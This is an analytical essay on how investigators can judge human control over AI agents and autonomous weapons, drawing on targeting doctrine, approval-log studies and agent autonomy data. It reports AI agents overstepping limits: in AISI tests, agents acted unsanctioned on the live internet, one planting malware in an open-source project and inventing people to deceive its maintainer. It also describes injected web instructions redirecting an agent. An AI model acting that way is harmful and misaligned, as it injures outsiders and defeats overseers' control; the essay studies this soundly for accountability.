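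This pilot looks a lot like Article 36's person at the fire button. But intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander had already examined and approved the target, so it would be odd to conclude that no human directed the bombing. Ekelhof would ask how the military organisation ensures control over critical targeting decisions, and she suggests that whether the pilot has meaningful control may be the wrong question. Many people make these targeting decisions at many points, often without any one of them making an ultimate decision.

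Some of the human decisions behind an attack are made very early. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes NATO targeting as a cycle of six phases. Before the cycle begins, the alliance's governing council issues political guidance that includes broad sets of approved targets. Staff later select particular targets from these sets, and can do so without having a weapon in mind. On this account, the stretch of activity to judge is the whole cycle of planning and decision. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute takes a similar view, using a hypothetical drone that fires while its operator is still deliberating and kills six noncombatants. The article extends the question of control to the drone's designers and the campaign planner who authorised the system.

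Defenders of the per-attack view can reply that, even after all this preparation, a human must still be involved at the end. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) accept that training and design matter, but they consider the final interaction between a human and a weapon, before the weapon uses force, the most important issue. At an online consultation of the expert group in May 2025, Human Rights Watch argued that people should exercise control at the time of attack, "not long before", because whether civilian harm is excessive depends on a rapidly changing situation. Australia, Brazil, France and Germany disagreed, at least in part, and said that compliance with the law does not always require direct control. Varella (2025) describes both positions in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*.

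However, a final human decision may not count for much if something else has already determined it. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, compares this to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because a police officer left the suspect's alibi out of the file. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the main explanation for the wrongful charge is the officer's choice of what to include. Davidovic is concerned about agents built on large language models, which select and interpret the data that commanders see. She proposes as a minimum that human judgement must be part of the explanation for an outcome, such as why a weapon struck one target and not another.

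Ekelhof's example challenges the per-attack view less than it first appears to. Her pilot did very little, but all the work before take-off was about one compound, and the people who approved it knew which compound it was. The example shows that several people may share the judgement behind an attack, but not that they can do without a judgement about that attack. This fits Article 36's requirement of one informed judgement. Roff later wrote for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that it is appropriate to view control "beyond limited engagements". An investigator can use Ekelhof's example to identify whose decisions to examine, and Article 36's requirement to check that those decisions concerned the specific attack.

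The two views lead to different judgments when the planners approve only a category of target and leave the weapon to find targets that fit it. Nobody then decides anything about this particular compound, however many people take part in the cycle. At the 2025 consultation, South Africa distinguished responsibility for engaging a target from responsibility for authorising the use of the weapon. The planners are clearly responsible for authorising its use, but it is much less clear who is responsible for engaging the compound.

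### Command in place of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to replace the idea of control with "meaningful human command", a term from a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt. The idea builds on mission command, in which a commander states an operation's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to carry it out. In meaningful human command, the subordinate may be a machine. On this view, the natural unit to judge is the mission. Hepworth and colleagues argue that close supervision gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive and relies on radio links that an enemy can jam. They add that armed forces already assign responsibility through command.

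In one fictional example, an unmanned vehicle evacuates a wounded soldier. The commander chooses one of three routes, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report back with a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time. Dust slows the vehicle, which adds 2–3%, and it informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7%, so the vehicle tries to message the commander, but it has no signal and takes the detour anyway. When the vehicle is partway through the detour, the commander receives the message and replies to approve it.

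Hepworth and colleagues consider this a success, and as an evacuation it probably is. But judging the mission as a whole makes it easy to overlook that the vehicle exceeded its authority and got permission afterwards. An investigator should record the breach and the later permission as separate facts. If a user discovers in the morning that an agent has robbed somebody, and keeps the money, the user has approved of the robbery and may well be guilty of something, but did not necessarily decide on it the night before.

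The story is also a fairly easy test, because the vehicle chooses a route and never has to choose whom to harm. Mission command between humans does extend to the use of force, but the human subordinate has legal duties, must judge each attack and can stand trial for it. If a machine takes that subordinate's place, nobody judges the individual attack unless another person is given that task. This seems to be the best argument available to defenders of the per-attack view. Hepworth and colleagues respond to worries about accountability by saying that a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment of a system. That is true, but it establishes only that someone deployed the system, which an investigator usually knows already.

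### Candidate units outside war

Civilian misuse has no legal unit that works like the attack. Criminal law divides conduct into offences, but an offence may consist of a single message or months of activity, and the divisions vary between countries. The investigator therefore has to choose which stretch of activity to judge, and there are at least four options.

The smallest stretch of activity to judge is the tool call, a single request from the agent to another program, for example to open a file or send an email. Tool calls are easy to count because logs usually record them. But a count gives the same weight to opening a help page as to sending a ransom demand, and the total depends on how the developer built the software.

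A consequential step is an action that harms or exposes someone, or gives the agent new power over them, such as breaking into an account, copying private records or moving money. Counting these steps removes most of the noise. But it can hide decisions made before the first one, including the choice of victims, and it gives considerable influence to whoever decides which steps are consequential.

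One reason to use the victim as the unit is that people suffer crimes individually. Human rights law, which applies outside war, provides some support. The Geneva Academy concludes that this law requires states to consider each use of force individually, and that humans must be personally engaged "in every instance of force application". But the choice of a victim does not show what the user wanted to happen to them. The debt collector and the extortionist in the earlier example could have handed over the same list of twelve companies. Judging by victim can also overlook people whom nobody chose, such as the customers whose records were on the server.

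Judging the whole campaign takes in all the preparation, which includes much of the best evidence of intention, but it hides any departure from the plan. A user who started a campaign against thirty firms appears to have directed everything in it, even if the agent did something to one firm that the user would have forbidden.

The parties will have a stake in this choice. Article 36 worried that armed forces would enlarge the unit so that a little human judgement covered a lot of violence. In a criminal case, a large unit helps the accuser, because the user undoubtedly started the campaign, while a small one helps the suspect, because the agent made nearly all the tool calls. The investigator should choose the unit, and write down the reasons, before working out what it implies about anyone.

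### The same campaign in four counts

An invented example shows how much the judgment depends on the stretch of activity chosen. A user names 30 firms and tells an agent to extort money from them. Over a week the agent takes 20,000 actions, most of them trivial. An investigator identifies 180 consequential steps, six for each firm: entering the network, taking over an administrator's account, copying records, locking the firm's files, sending a demand and collecting the payment. The user approved 150 of these steps, and the agent took the other 30 without asking.

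| Unit | Total | Chosen or approved by the user | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent action | 20,000 | 150 | 0.75% |
| Consequential step | 180 | 150 | 83% |
| Victim | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Whole campaign | 1 | 1 | 100% |

All four results are arithmetically correct. A defence lawyer could say a machine carried out 99.25% of the operation, and a prosecutor could say the user chose every victim.

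The figure of 0.75% is the least informative because it depends on how many actions the agent takes, even when the user's behavior stays the same. If a poor connection had forced the agent to repeat many requests, it might have taken 40,000 actions, and the human share would have fallen to 0.375%. If the developer had combined every ten actions into one command, the agent would have taken about 2,000, and the share would have risen to 7.5%.

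The 83% figure is better, but it doesn't show where the 30 unapproved steps fall, which is what an investigator most needs to know. Two different cases would produce the same figure. In the first, the agent locked the files at all 30 firms without asking, and the user approved everything else. So the user directed the thefts and the demands, and the doubt concerns one kind of damage to every firm. In the second, the user approved all six steps at 25 firms, then stopped answering, and the agent dealt with the last five alone. Here the doubt concerns everything that happened to those five firms, although the user had named them.

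Doing a large share of the work does not prove that someone is directing it either. An agent with no access to email might select the victims, write the messages and tell a person what to paste and where. The person might then do most of the work by hand while the agent makes nearly all the choices. Armed forces also separate labour from authority. Ekelhof writes that intelligence personnel arguably perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting, to show that intelligence work belongs in the debate about control. That seems right, but it does not follow that the analysts, rather than the commander, are directing the campaign.

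A percentage of work automated, such as Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80–90% of the work in one hacking campaign, measures how much labour the agent saved. A provider can use it to estimate how far its model helps criminals. But to establish who directed an operation, an investigator has to find the decisions that explain what happened to the victims, as Davidovic suggests for weapons, and there may be very few of them. In the invented campaign, the one short message listing 30 names explains more of what happened to the victims than any thousand of the agent's actions.

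### Consequential steps, grouped by victim

The consequential step, with steps grouped by victim, is probably the most useful unit for judging civilian misuse. It is the closest equivalent to an attack in Article 36's sense because it is done to a particular target at a particular time. It is small enough to reveal a departure from the plan but large enough for a person to have made a real decision about it, and it stays the same when a developer alters the software.

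To decide which steps are consequential, the investigator can ask whether the victim would have had reason to complain about each step even if nothing else had followed. A firm would complain about a copied customer list, but not about a visit to its public website. It is best to list the consequential steps before checking which ones the user approved, because the investigator may otherwise be tempted to leave out the inconvenient ones.

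With this unit, the user need not have approved each step as it came up. A user who wrote at the start "copy their records and demand payment" had already decided on those steps for every firm on the list. The Australian article's condition about planning assumptions helps in judging whether an earlier decision covers a later step. It does if it was about that victim and that kind of act, and the facts behind it were still true. By this test, the instruction covers a demand sent five days later but not locking files, which it never mentioned, unless other evidence shows the user expected that.

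In several kinds of case, this unit will mislead:

- Some harms build up from steps that are harmless individually. An agent may collect public facts about a woman's routine until a stalker knows where she will be at any hour. She might have no reason to complain about any one search, so the investigator should judge everything the agent did concerning her as a whole.
- In some operations, the user never chooses individual victims. If an agent posts a fraudulent advertisement and deals with whoever answers, an investigator who looks for a decision about each victim will find none. The decision to examine is the one to defraud anybody who replied.
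- The decisive choice may come before the first consequential step, when the user removes a safeguard or gives the agent stolen passwords. The investigator should use the whole campaign as a source of evidence about such choices, even when making separate findings for each victim.
- A step may become consequential only in hindsight. An agent that opens a routine settings file may find a password there and use it an hour later. The user who allowed the agent to read the file did not thereby decide on the break-in, and the investigator should judge that permission by what the user knew when giving it.

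## Checking whether an approval was a real decision

After listing the consequential steps and finding which ones the user approved, the investigator has to work out whether those approvals were real decisions. Many AI agents stop at approval points, where they wait for a human to permit the next step, usually with a click. The person at the fire button in Article 36's example also gave permission every time. A recorded click establishes that somebody had a chance to decide, but not that they used it.

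### Four conditions for a real approval

The 2016 criteria for information and timely judgement supply most of the test. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) turned them into questions for officials who review new weapons. Can a commander know enough about where and when the weapon might apply force to judge whether an attack is lawful and desirable? What can the system report back while it runs, and is that enough for an informed judgement about letting it continue? Can the commander deactivate it or change its parameters? Those questions are about what a system allows in general. If an investigator asks them about one person and one step, they yield the first three of these conditions:

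1. The person knew what would happen, and to whom.
2. The person had time to consider it.
3. The person could refuse, and a refusal would have taken effect.
4. The person would have refused a bad proposal.

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes control over civilian systems in much the same terms as the second and third conditions. People must be able to make informed choices in adequate time, and those choices must actually shape what the system does. In the paper's medical example, a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic program's conclusion must be able to change it, and the changed version must be the final one. By this standard, a "no" button is not enough if the agent then achieves the same result another way.

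The fourth condition is that the person would reject some proposals. It is on neither list, but the fire-button example shows why it is needed. Suppose the person at the button reads a full description of every target, has an hour to think about each one and has a working "cancel" button, yet presses "fire" whatever the target is. The first three conditions hold, but the outcome doesn't depend on the person's judgement.

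What counts as a bad proposal depends on the setting. For a soldier, it is one that breaks the law or the mission's orders. For an extortionist, it may be a ransom note whose demand is too low. An extortionist who rejects such a note has made a real decision by their own standard, however repellent that standard is. The conditions test only whether someone made a decision, not whether it was wrong, which is a question for the law.

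The person may also have made the real decision before the click. A user who spends an evening writing a ransom note and then takes two seconds to approve sending it has had plenty of time to think. The investigator should therefore apply the conditions to everything the person had learned and thought about by the time they approved. Records can often settle the first three conditions. The fourth concerns something that did not happen, so the investigator has to infer it from how the person treated other proposals.

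### Two cases from war

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three people in total. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. Drawing on a Ministry of Defence report and later analyses, the paper describes a chain of human and machine failures. An error in an automated decision aid started the chain, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed to it.

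The Patriot cases support the conclusion that when an organisation makes the machine's answer the default, anyone who wants to refuse has to break with routine, which makes the fourth condition harder to meet. This is narrower than the claim they are often used to illustrate, that people trust machines too much. The cases do not establish that a more attentive crew would have held fire. If the equipment presents a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile, a careful operator may be just as mistaken as a careless one, and then the first condition has failed. Two accidents also cannot show how often crews correctly overrode the system.

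More direct testimony about approvals comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published a report by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who had spoken to six intelligence officers. It described Lavender, an AI-based tool that the Israeli army reportedly used to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In The Guardian's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, one user of the tool describes spending 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to a passage of the +972 report that Longreads (2024) reprinted, officers early in the war did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had chosen somebody. One source said they usually used the 20 seconds only to check that the target was male.

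The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in its reply to the Guardian. It says it does not use AI to identify operatives or to predict who is one. It says the supposed system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces may attack. It also says that its directives require analysts to examine targets independently, and that its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and civilian harm expected from each strike.

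Outsiders have no good way to settle the dispute. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the officers were unnamed and their accounts unverified. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, argues that nobody can fully assess the claims unless the army opens its systems to inspection. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile the two accounts, which conflict less over approvals than they first seem to. The army describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did, so both could be accurate if the directives demanded an independent examination and staff treated a 20-second look as one. The officer also spoke of 20 seconds "at this stage", so there may have been further checks before a strike.

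If the officers' account is accurate, they made a real decision about whether the target was male, but not about whether he belonged to an armed group. Checking that a target was male makes sense only if an officer would have refused a woman, and the officer had the information, the time and the ability to refuse. The officer had neither the information nor the time to form a view on membership of an armed group. An investigator should therefore ask which facts an approval covered, since one approval can be a real decision about one fact and a formality about another.

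The workload doesn't fully explain the haste either, since checking 60 targets at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes. The officers may have had many other duties, but it seems that the procedure required very little of them and that more time would not necessarily have produced a better check.

### An experiment with 9,000 people

Horowitz and Kahn tried to measure how readily people in general defer to a machine, which testimony about one army cannot show. They tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including China, Russia, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to say whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with 7 or 10 seconds per round and the aircraft partly or fully obscured.

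In each of these rounds, the participant first gave an answer and then, except in a control condition, received a recommendation. It came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which the instructions described as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. The participant could then keep the first answer or change it. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right.

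Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they got advice. With AI advice, they switched about 3.5 percentage points more often when the task was harder, and slightly more often when the algorithm was described as well tested. Horowitz and Kahn, who were most interested in the effect of knowing about AI, estimate that the probability of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. They conclude that a little familiarity makes people overconfident in AI and that greater familiarity corrects this.

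The pattern is plausible, but switching answers is not necessarily a sign of automation bias. The main measure counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. In the practice rounds, participants correctly identified an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of five, which is little better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice. They also answered before seeing the machine's advice, whereas an officer or user at an approval point sees the machine's proposal first. Seeing the proposal first may make it easier to go along with, but this experiment did not test that.

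Horowitz and Kahn argue that the general public is a reasonable substitute for the fairly junior personnel who identify aircraft. They may be right, but nobody in the survey risked shooting down a colleague. The main limit for an investigator is that a difference of nine percentage points between groups is almost no evidence about one person, so a suspect's expertise in AI would not establish that they checked what the agent proposed.

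### How people supervise AI agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides more recent evidence from millions of interactions with the company's Claude models, including sessions with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%.

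Interruptions rose as well. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as people no longer approving each action and instead watching for trouble, which seems partly right. When Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These users were paying attention to whether the work was going well, but it is less clear that they would have noticed something harmful in work that was going well. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, since those who disliked the agent presumably stopped using it.

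Humans were involved less often in harder tasks. In software that other companies had built on Claude, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks, such as finding unknown security flaws. Anthropic warns that it sees these calls one at a time and may miss a human who reviews the work later. It also found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

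Those questions are useful, but they give the agent some influence over what its user gets to decide. Davidovic makes this point about military agents built on language models, which can judge for themselves when to consult a human. Even if a developer writes a rule about when to ask, the model may have to interpret it. An approval log may therefore leave out steps that the agent never put to the user, who could not have caught them by reviewing requests more carefully.

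Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents. A plan sets out what the agent intends before it has done the work, whereas a permission request may concern one technical command among hundreds, most of them harmless. An approved plan is therefore probably much better evidence of a real decision than a long run of approved commands, and an investigator should look for one first.

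The 97% could mean that 97% of the requests should have been approved, so Anthropic also tested whether people would notice a bad one. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% refused when it came after 50 or more other requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

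This is the most direct test of the fourth condition in any of these studies, and on the face of it about six people in seven failed. But Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was announcing that the automated checker would replace manual approval as the default. The testers might also have been more careful with their own files than in a test environment, where a ruined file did them no harm, though they knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. The decline during a session fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. However, testers who got through 50 requests before the dangerous one may also have been quicker to approve requests from the start.

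Anthropic's figures from real use bear on a different inference, that a user who approved a harmful action wanted it. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated checker. A model graded the sessions, and flagged sessions are not typical. Still, in some of them a person had the power to approve every action and the agent did serious damage that the person had not requested.

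Research from outside the AI companies suggests that people sometimes trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online experiment in which people checked facts with the help of AI predictions. Participants gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. But they also put in less effort when the predictions were confident. Fact-checking differs greatly from supervising an agent, and no participant had to approve an action. If the result carries over, a user might be sceptical of an agent's claims in general and still hardly look at a confidently worded request. It would then be worth recording how confidently the agent worded each request.

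### What an approval log can prove

An invented case shows how an investigator can use such evidence. Over four evenings, an agent copied customer records from 30 companies and sent each company a demand for money. The user says they asked for reminders about unpaid invoices and clicked through the rest. According to the log, the user accepted 147 of the agent's 150 permission requests, and the median response time was 12 seconds.

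The user accepted 98% of requests, close to the 97% that Anthropic found among its users generally. At 97%, a user would refuse four or five requests out of 150, and this user refused three. The rate therefore doesn't help distinguish a criminal from a programmer doing ordinary work. A prosecutor could argue from it that the user authorised nearly everything, and a defence lawyer could argue that nobody who agrees to 98% of requests is reading them.

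The median response time, about 12 seconds, is a little more useful. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a person can read 48 words in that time, which is enough for a short request but not for the 400-line script that the request might permit. The reading time could also have been much shorter, because the response time includes any time the user spent looking at something else.

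A median can also hide the responses that matter most. Suppose 120 of the requests were for routine steps and 30 were for permission to send the demands. If the user spent between 5 and 20 seconds on each routine request and two minutes on each demand, the median could still be 12 seconds, even though the user spent an hour reading demands. So the investigator should separate the consequential steps from the routine ones before calculating anything.

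By itself, the log supports only three findings: somebody with access to the account was answering, the user had repeated opportunities to stop the agent, and many of the answers came too fast for a close reading of anything long. It doesn't establish whether the user knew about the theft. To determine that, the investigator needs to know what else happened around the time of the clicks.

The three refusals could settle whether the approvals were real decisions. If the user turned down three demands because the sums were too low and typed in higher ones, they had read those demands and were able to change them, and it is hard to believe they took the other 27 for invoice reminders. If all three refusals came on the first evening and kept the agent from installing software on the user's own laptop, they show that the user could refuse and was careful about their own machine, but they are weak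 evidence of how the user made decisions about the companies. A refusal to let the agent contact a hospital would suggest that the user had weighed the harm and accepted it for everybody else.

Edits and questions are also evidence of a real decision. A user who corrects the name of a company in a demand has at least opened the text. A user who asks the agent whether a company keeps backups is thinking about what the company will do when its files are gone. Either is stronger evidence than a hundred approvals clicked without explanation, although it counts most for the step it concerns and for later steps of the same kind.

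The investigator also needs to compare the exact words on the user's screen with the commands the agent then ran. A request might have read "update contact records for company 14" while the script copied the company's whole customer database. Approving that request would not show that the user knew about the copying, however long they spent reading it. It would also matter whether the user could have opened the full script, whether they did, and who was responsible for the omission. A user who had told the agent at the outset to keep its requests vague would have little basis for complaining about the missing detail.

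### When the inattention is deliberate

If an army claims that a human controls its weapons, but the human approved an attack without paying attention, the claim is false for that attack, whatever the reason for the inattention. The person who clicked may then be blamed for a procedure that others designed. Roff and Moyes discuss what such a person could be held responsible for. On one view, a commander could be responsible for recklessness at most after a war crime by an autonomous weapon, but they note that international law has no framework for prosecuting individuals for recklessness during hostilities. Roff herself suggested dereliction of duty. She compared advanced autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to locate mines, whose handlers must train and look after them properly.

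A soldier's job requires this kind of care, but nobody has a duty to commit fraud carefully. The difference is clearest in the fourth condition. A user who would have accepted any method that brought in money fails it completely, because no proposal would have struck them as bad. When a soldier fails this condition, a necessary judgement is missing. The user may fail it because they had already decided that they did not mind what the agent did, and the investigator should look for evidence of that decision in the instructions, the choice of victims and the preparations.

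Some users may go further and arrange not to find out. Common-law courts often treat deliberate avoidance of the truth, usually called wilful blindness, much like knowledge, though the rules differ between countries. But not every careless user should be treated as guilty. The honest creditor from the earlier example could produce the same log as an extortionist, including the 147 acceptances and the 12 seconds.

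Turning approvals off isn't suspicious in itself either. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and the users are overwhelmingly people writing software. The timing may be more revealing. A user who switched approvals off at the start of a project was probably saving effort, but one who did so immediately after a request mentioned stolen records needs to explain why. The investigator can also look for a point when it became hard for the user not to know what the agent was doing. Suppose one of the companies wrote back to ask how the sender got its customer list, and the user opened the message. A creditor who thought the agent was sending reminders would be alarmed and stop it. If the user went back to clicking "yes", the later approvals are stronger evidence of a real decision than the earlier ones, even if they were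 just as quick.

When applied to civilian misuse, the check is therefore more informative when approvals pass than when they fail. Approvals that meet all four conditions are strong evidence that the user directed those steps. A failure shows only that the user did not direct the operation through those approvals, and the user may have directed it in some other way or not at all.

Investigators may soon have fewer human approvals to examine. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automated checking the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. When the provider's checker lets an action through, that should not count as the user's decision. But the human approvals that remain could be more informative than the old ones. If the checker blocks an action, the agent may look for a safer route or ask the user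 directly, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session it goes back to requesting manual approval. A user who approves an action at that point has had some warning that something was wrong, and investigators can tell how much from the warning's wording.

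## Checking limits, changes of aim and the power to stop

A user who approves nothing while an agent runs may still control it by setting limits beforehand and being able to halt it. Armed forces already depend on this kind of control, since nobody can approve what a sensor-fused munition does after launch. In a criminal inquiry, the limits are also evidence of what the user wanted. A user who tells an agent to demand no more than £20,000 from any firm, and to stop after ten payments, has clearly decided on extortion, even if they never approve a single step.

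### The draft measures as questions about an agent

The December 2025 draft of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts lists limits on what a weapon may do after activation. Each limit has a rough counterpart for an AI agent.

| What the draft limits | Question about an agent | Where the answer may be |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | What kinds of people, companies or accounts did the user choose or rule out? | Instructions, lists of victims, exclusions |
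| Duration | How long could the agent run before somebody had to renew its permission? | Schedules, session settings, expiry dates on access keys |
| Area | Which accounts and computer systems could it reach? | Permissions, network settings, passwords it held |
| Number of engagements | How many consequential steps could it take, and against how many victims? | Sending limits, spending caps |
| Changes to mission parameters | Could the agent change its own targets, methods or limits, and did it? | Saved plans, working notes, earlier versions of its instructions |
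| Deactivation | Who could stop it, how quickly, and would it ever stop by itself? | Account controls, alerts, shutdown times |

A target can stop belonging to a permitted type, as in the ICRC's example of a bus that carries soldiers only for a while. Similarly, if a user tells an agent to press every company with an unpaid invoice, a company that pays on Tuesday no longer fits the category. A threat that reaches it on Thursday breaks the user's limit, even though the company was a permitted target when the agent started.

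The investigator should also find out whether the user's limit was enforced or only stated. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, points out that telling a model to stay away from an outside service is not enough if the agent has working credentials and a route to that service. A stated limit, if sincere, shows what the user wanted, while an enforced one shows what the user could prevent.

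Some users will state limits they don't mean, since it is easy to type "stay within the law" above a file of stolen passwords. A limit is more believable if the user gave something up to keep it, for example by letting a spending cap end a profitable run, or if the user reacted when the agent broke it.

### Whether a larger area and a longer run mean less control

Article 36 claims that, in settings of equal complexity, operating over a larger area or for a longer time means less control. This claim rests on prediction, because control is a way of achieving what the commander intends and works only as far as the commander can foresee the outcome.

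For a weapon, Article 36 could reasonably treat time as a measure of how much might change after launch, and a weapon usually does few things in that time. The duration of a software operation is a poor guide to how many actions it includes. One agent might send a false invoice to 5,000 customers in four minutes, while another might take a week to send forty. Hardly anything around the four-minute operation would change while it ran, but nobody could check the first result before the last invoice went out.

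The length of a run also depends on which model the user picked. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI gave agents a single objective inside a simulated company network and left them to pursue it on their own. The median run took 15.4 hours with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours with the older GPT-6 Astra. Human involvement was the same in both cases, so it would be odd to conclude that people had much less control over the older model just because it took longer. In a real company the extra day might make some difference, because staff change passwords and delete accounts, but this network had no real users.

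The number of consequential steps since a person last looked at the results is a better measure than hours. Hours are still useful for judging whether the facts behind an earlier decision have remained true.

Limits on area are harder to apply, because the condition of equal complexity rarely holds. Five thousand online shops that all run the same software are a bit like Article 36's open sea, since someone who understands one shop understands most of the rest. A single factory's network may contain email, payroll and the machines on the production floor, and understanding the email system is little help in predicting what happens if the agent reaches the machines. AISI's simulated network was small, but it had separate corporate, management and research sections, and its builders didn't fully know its boundaries. According to Help Net Security, a router misconfiguration allowed the model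 to disguise its connections as internal ones and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers.

Article 36's reasoning applies to AI agents if "area" means the variety of systems within reach and "duration" mostly means the number of steps between human checks. But it has different implications in a criminal case, because although an agent with access to everything is under less control than one confined to a mailbox, the user may have given it that access on purpose.

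The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends live monitoring and recurrent authorisation of advanced models, so that permission lapses unless somebody renews it. This would be the nearest civilian equivalent to a limit on duration. Where a provider has such a system, each renewal gives the investigator a dated decision by a person who could have seen what the agent had done by then.

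### New means, wider targets and new aims

An agent that departs from its instructions may pursue the same aim by new means, go after a wider set of targets, or take up a new aim. The draft's measure on mission parameters requires human intervention for any significant change by the weapon, whichever of the three it is. That is sensible for a rule about what to permit, but too crude for deciding who directed a harm that has already happened.

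If the user's aim was already criminal, the agent's choice of a new method should usually count for little against a finding of human direction. Suppose a user tells an agent to break into a firm's accounts by guessing passwords, and it tricks an employee with a false login page instead. The user still got the break-in they wanted. But a new method does count when it causes a kind of harm the user had not accepted, such as locking a firm's files when the instruction was only to copy them. If the original aim was lawful, as with the creditor who wanted overdue invoices paid, only the new method is criminal, and this counts heavily in the user's favour.

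When an agent adds targets to an operation, only the attacks on those targets become harder to attribute to the user's direction. If a user names thirty firms and the agent goes on to attack five of their suppliers, the user still directed the attacks on the thirty. The wording of the list may decide who directed the attacks on the suppliers, because "start with these" allows further targets and "only these" does not. An agent may also attack the wrong company because two companies have similar names. The agent has then mistaken the target's identity rather than decided to widen the operation, and many legal systems do not reduce an offender's liability for this kind of mistake.

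A new aim is the strongest evidence that the user was not directing the agent, because nothing the user decided explains it. Another person may have supplied the aim. For example, an agent collecting ransoms for its user may read instructions that a stranger hid on a web page and start sending the money to the stranger. The stranger directed those transfers, but the user still directed the earlier ransom collection. If the user notices the new aim and lets the agent continue, it becomes hard for the user to deny responsibility for the later steps as well.

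Whether a change counts as a new means or a new aim depends on how broadly one describes the original aim. If the aim was "money from these companies", almost any crime is a new means to it. If it was "payment of fourteen false invoices", then theft followed by a threat looks like a new aim. A prosecutor will prefer the broad description and a defence lawyer the narrow one. The investigator can avoid choosing between them by recording what the user had accepted doing to the victims, using evidence that predates the departure. In the false-invoice version of the extortion case, the user had accepted deceiving the companies but, as far as the evidence shows, not robbing or threatening them. That finding is the same whether the change is called a new means or a new aim.

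### How often agents exceed their scope in tests

A suspect may blame the agent, and agents do sometimes take actions that nobody authorised. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which seven models tried to solve two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst attempt, an agent hid malware in a code change for an open-source project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it.

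Anthropic's Mythos 5, a restricted model for cybersecurity work, accounted for 17 of the actions in 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining 44 runs, with five other models, produced none. By subtraction, Mythos 5 exceeded its scope in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or about 3%. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) notes that AISI has not shown that it tested the models under matching conditions, so these percentages can't be used to rank the models. The total of 19 actions is also a poor measure of how common the behaviour is, because most of them came from one agent's sustained effort, including 34 hours on the open-source project alone.

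The conditions made trouble more likely. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not solve the exercise within the intended scope, but AISI found the same behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed. The agents chose their targets fairly arbitrarily. One agent noticed a developer because a repository's name matched a keyword from the exercise.

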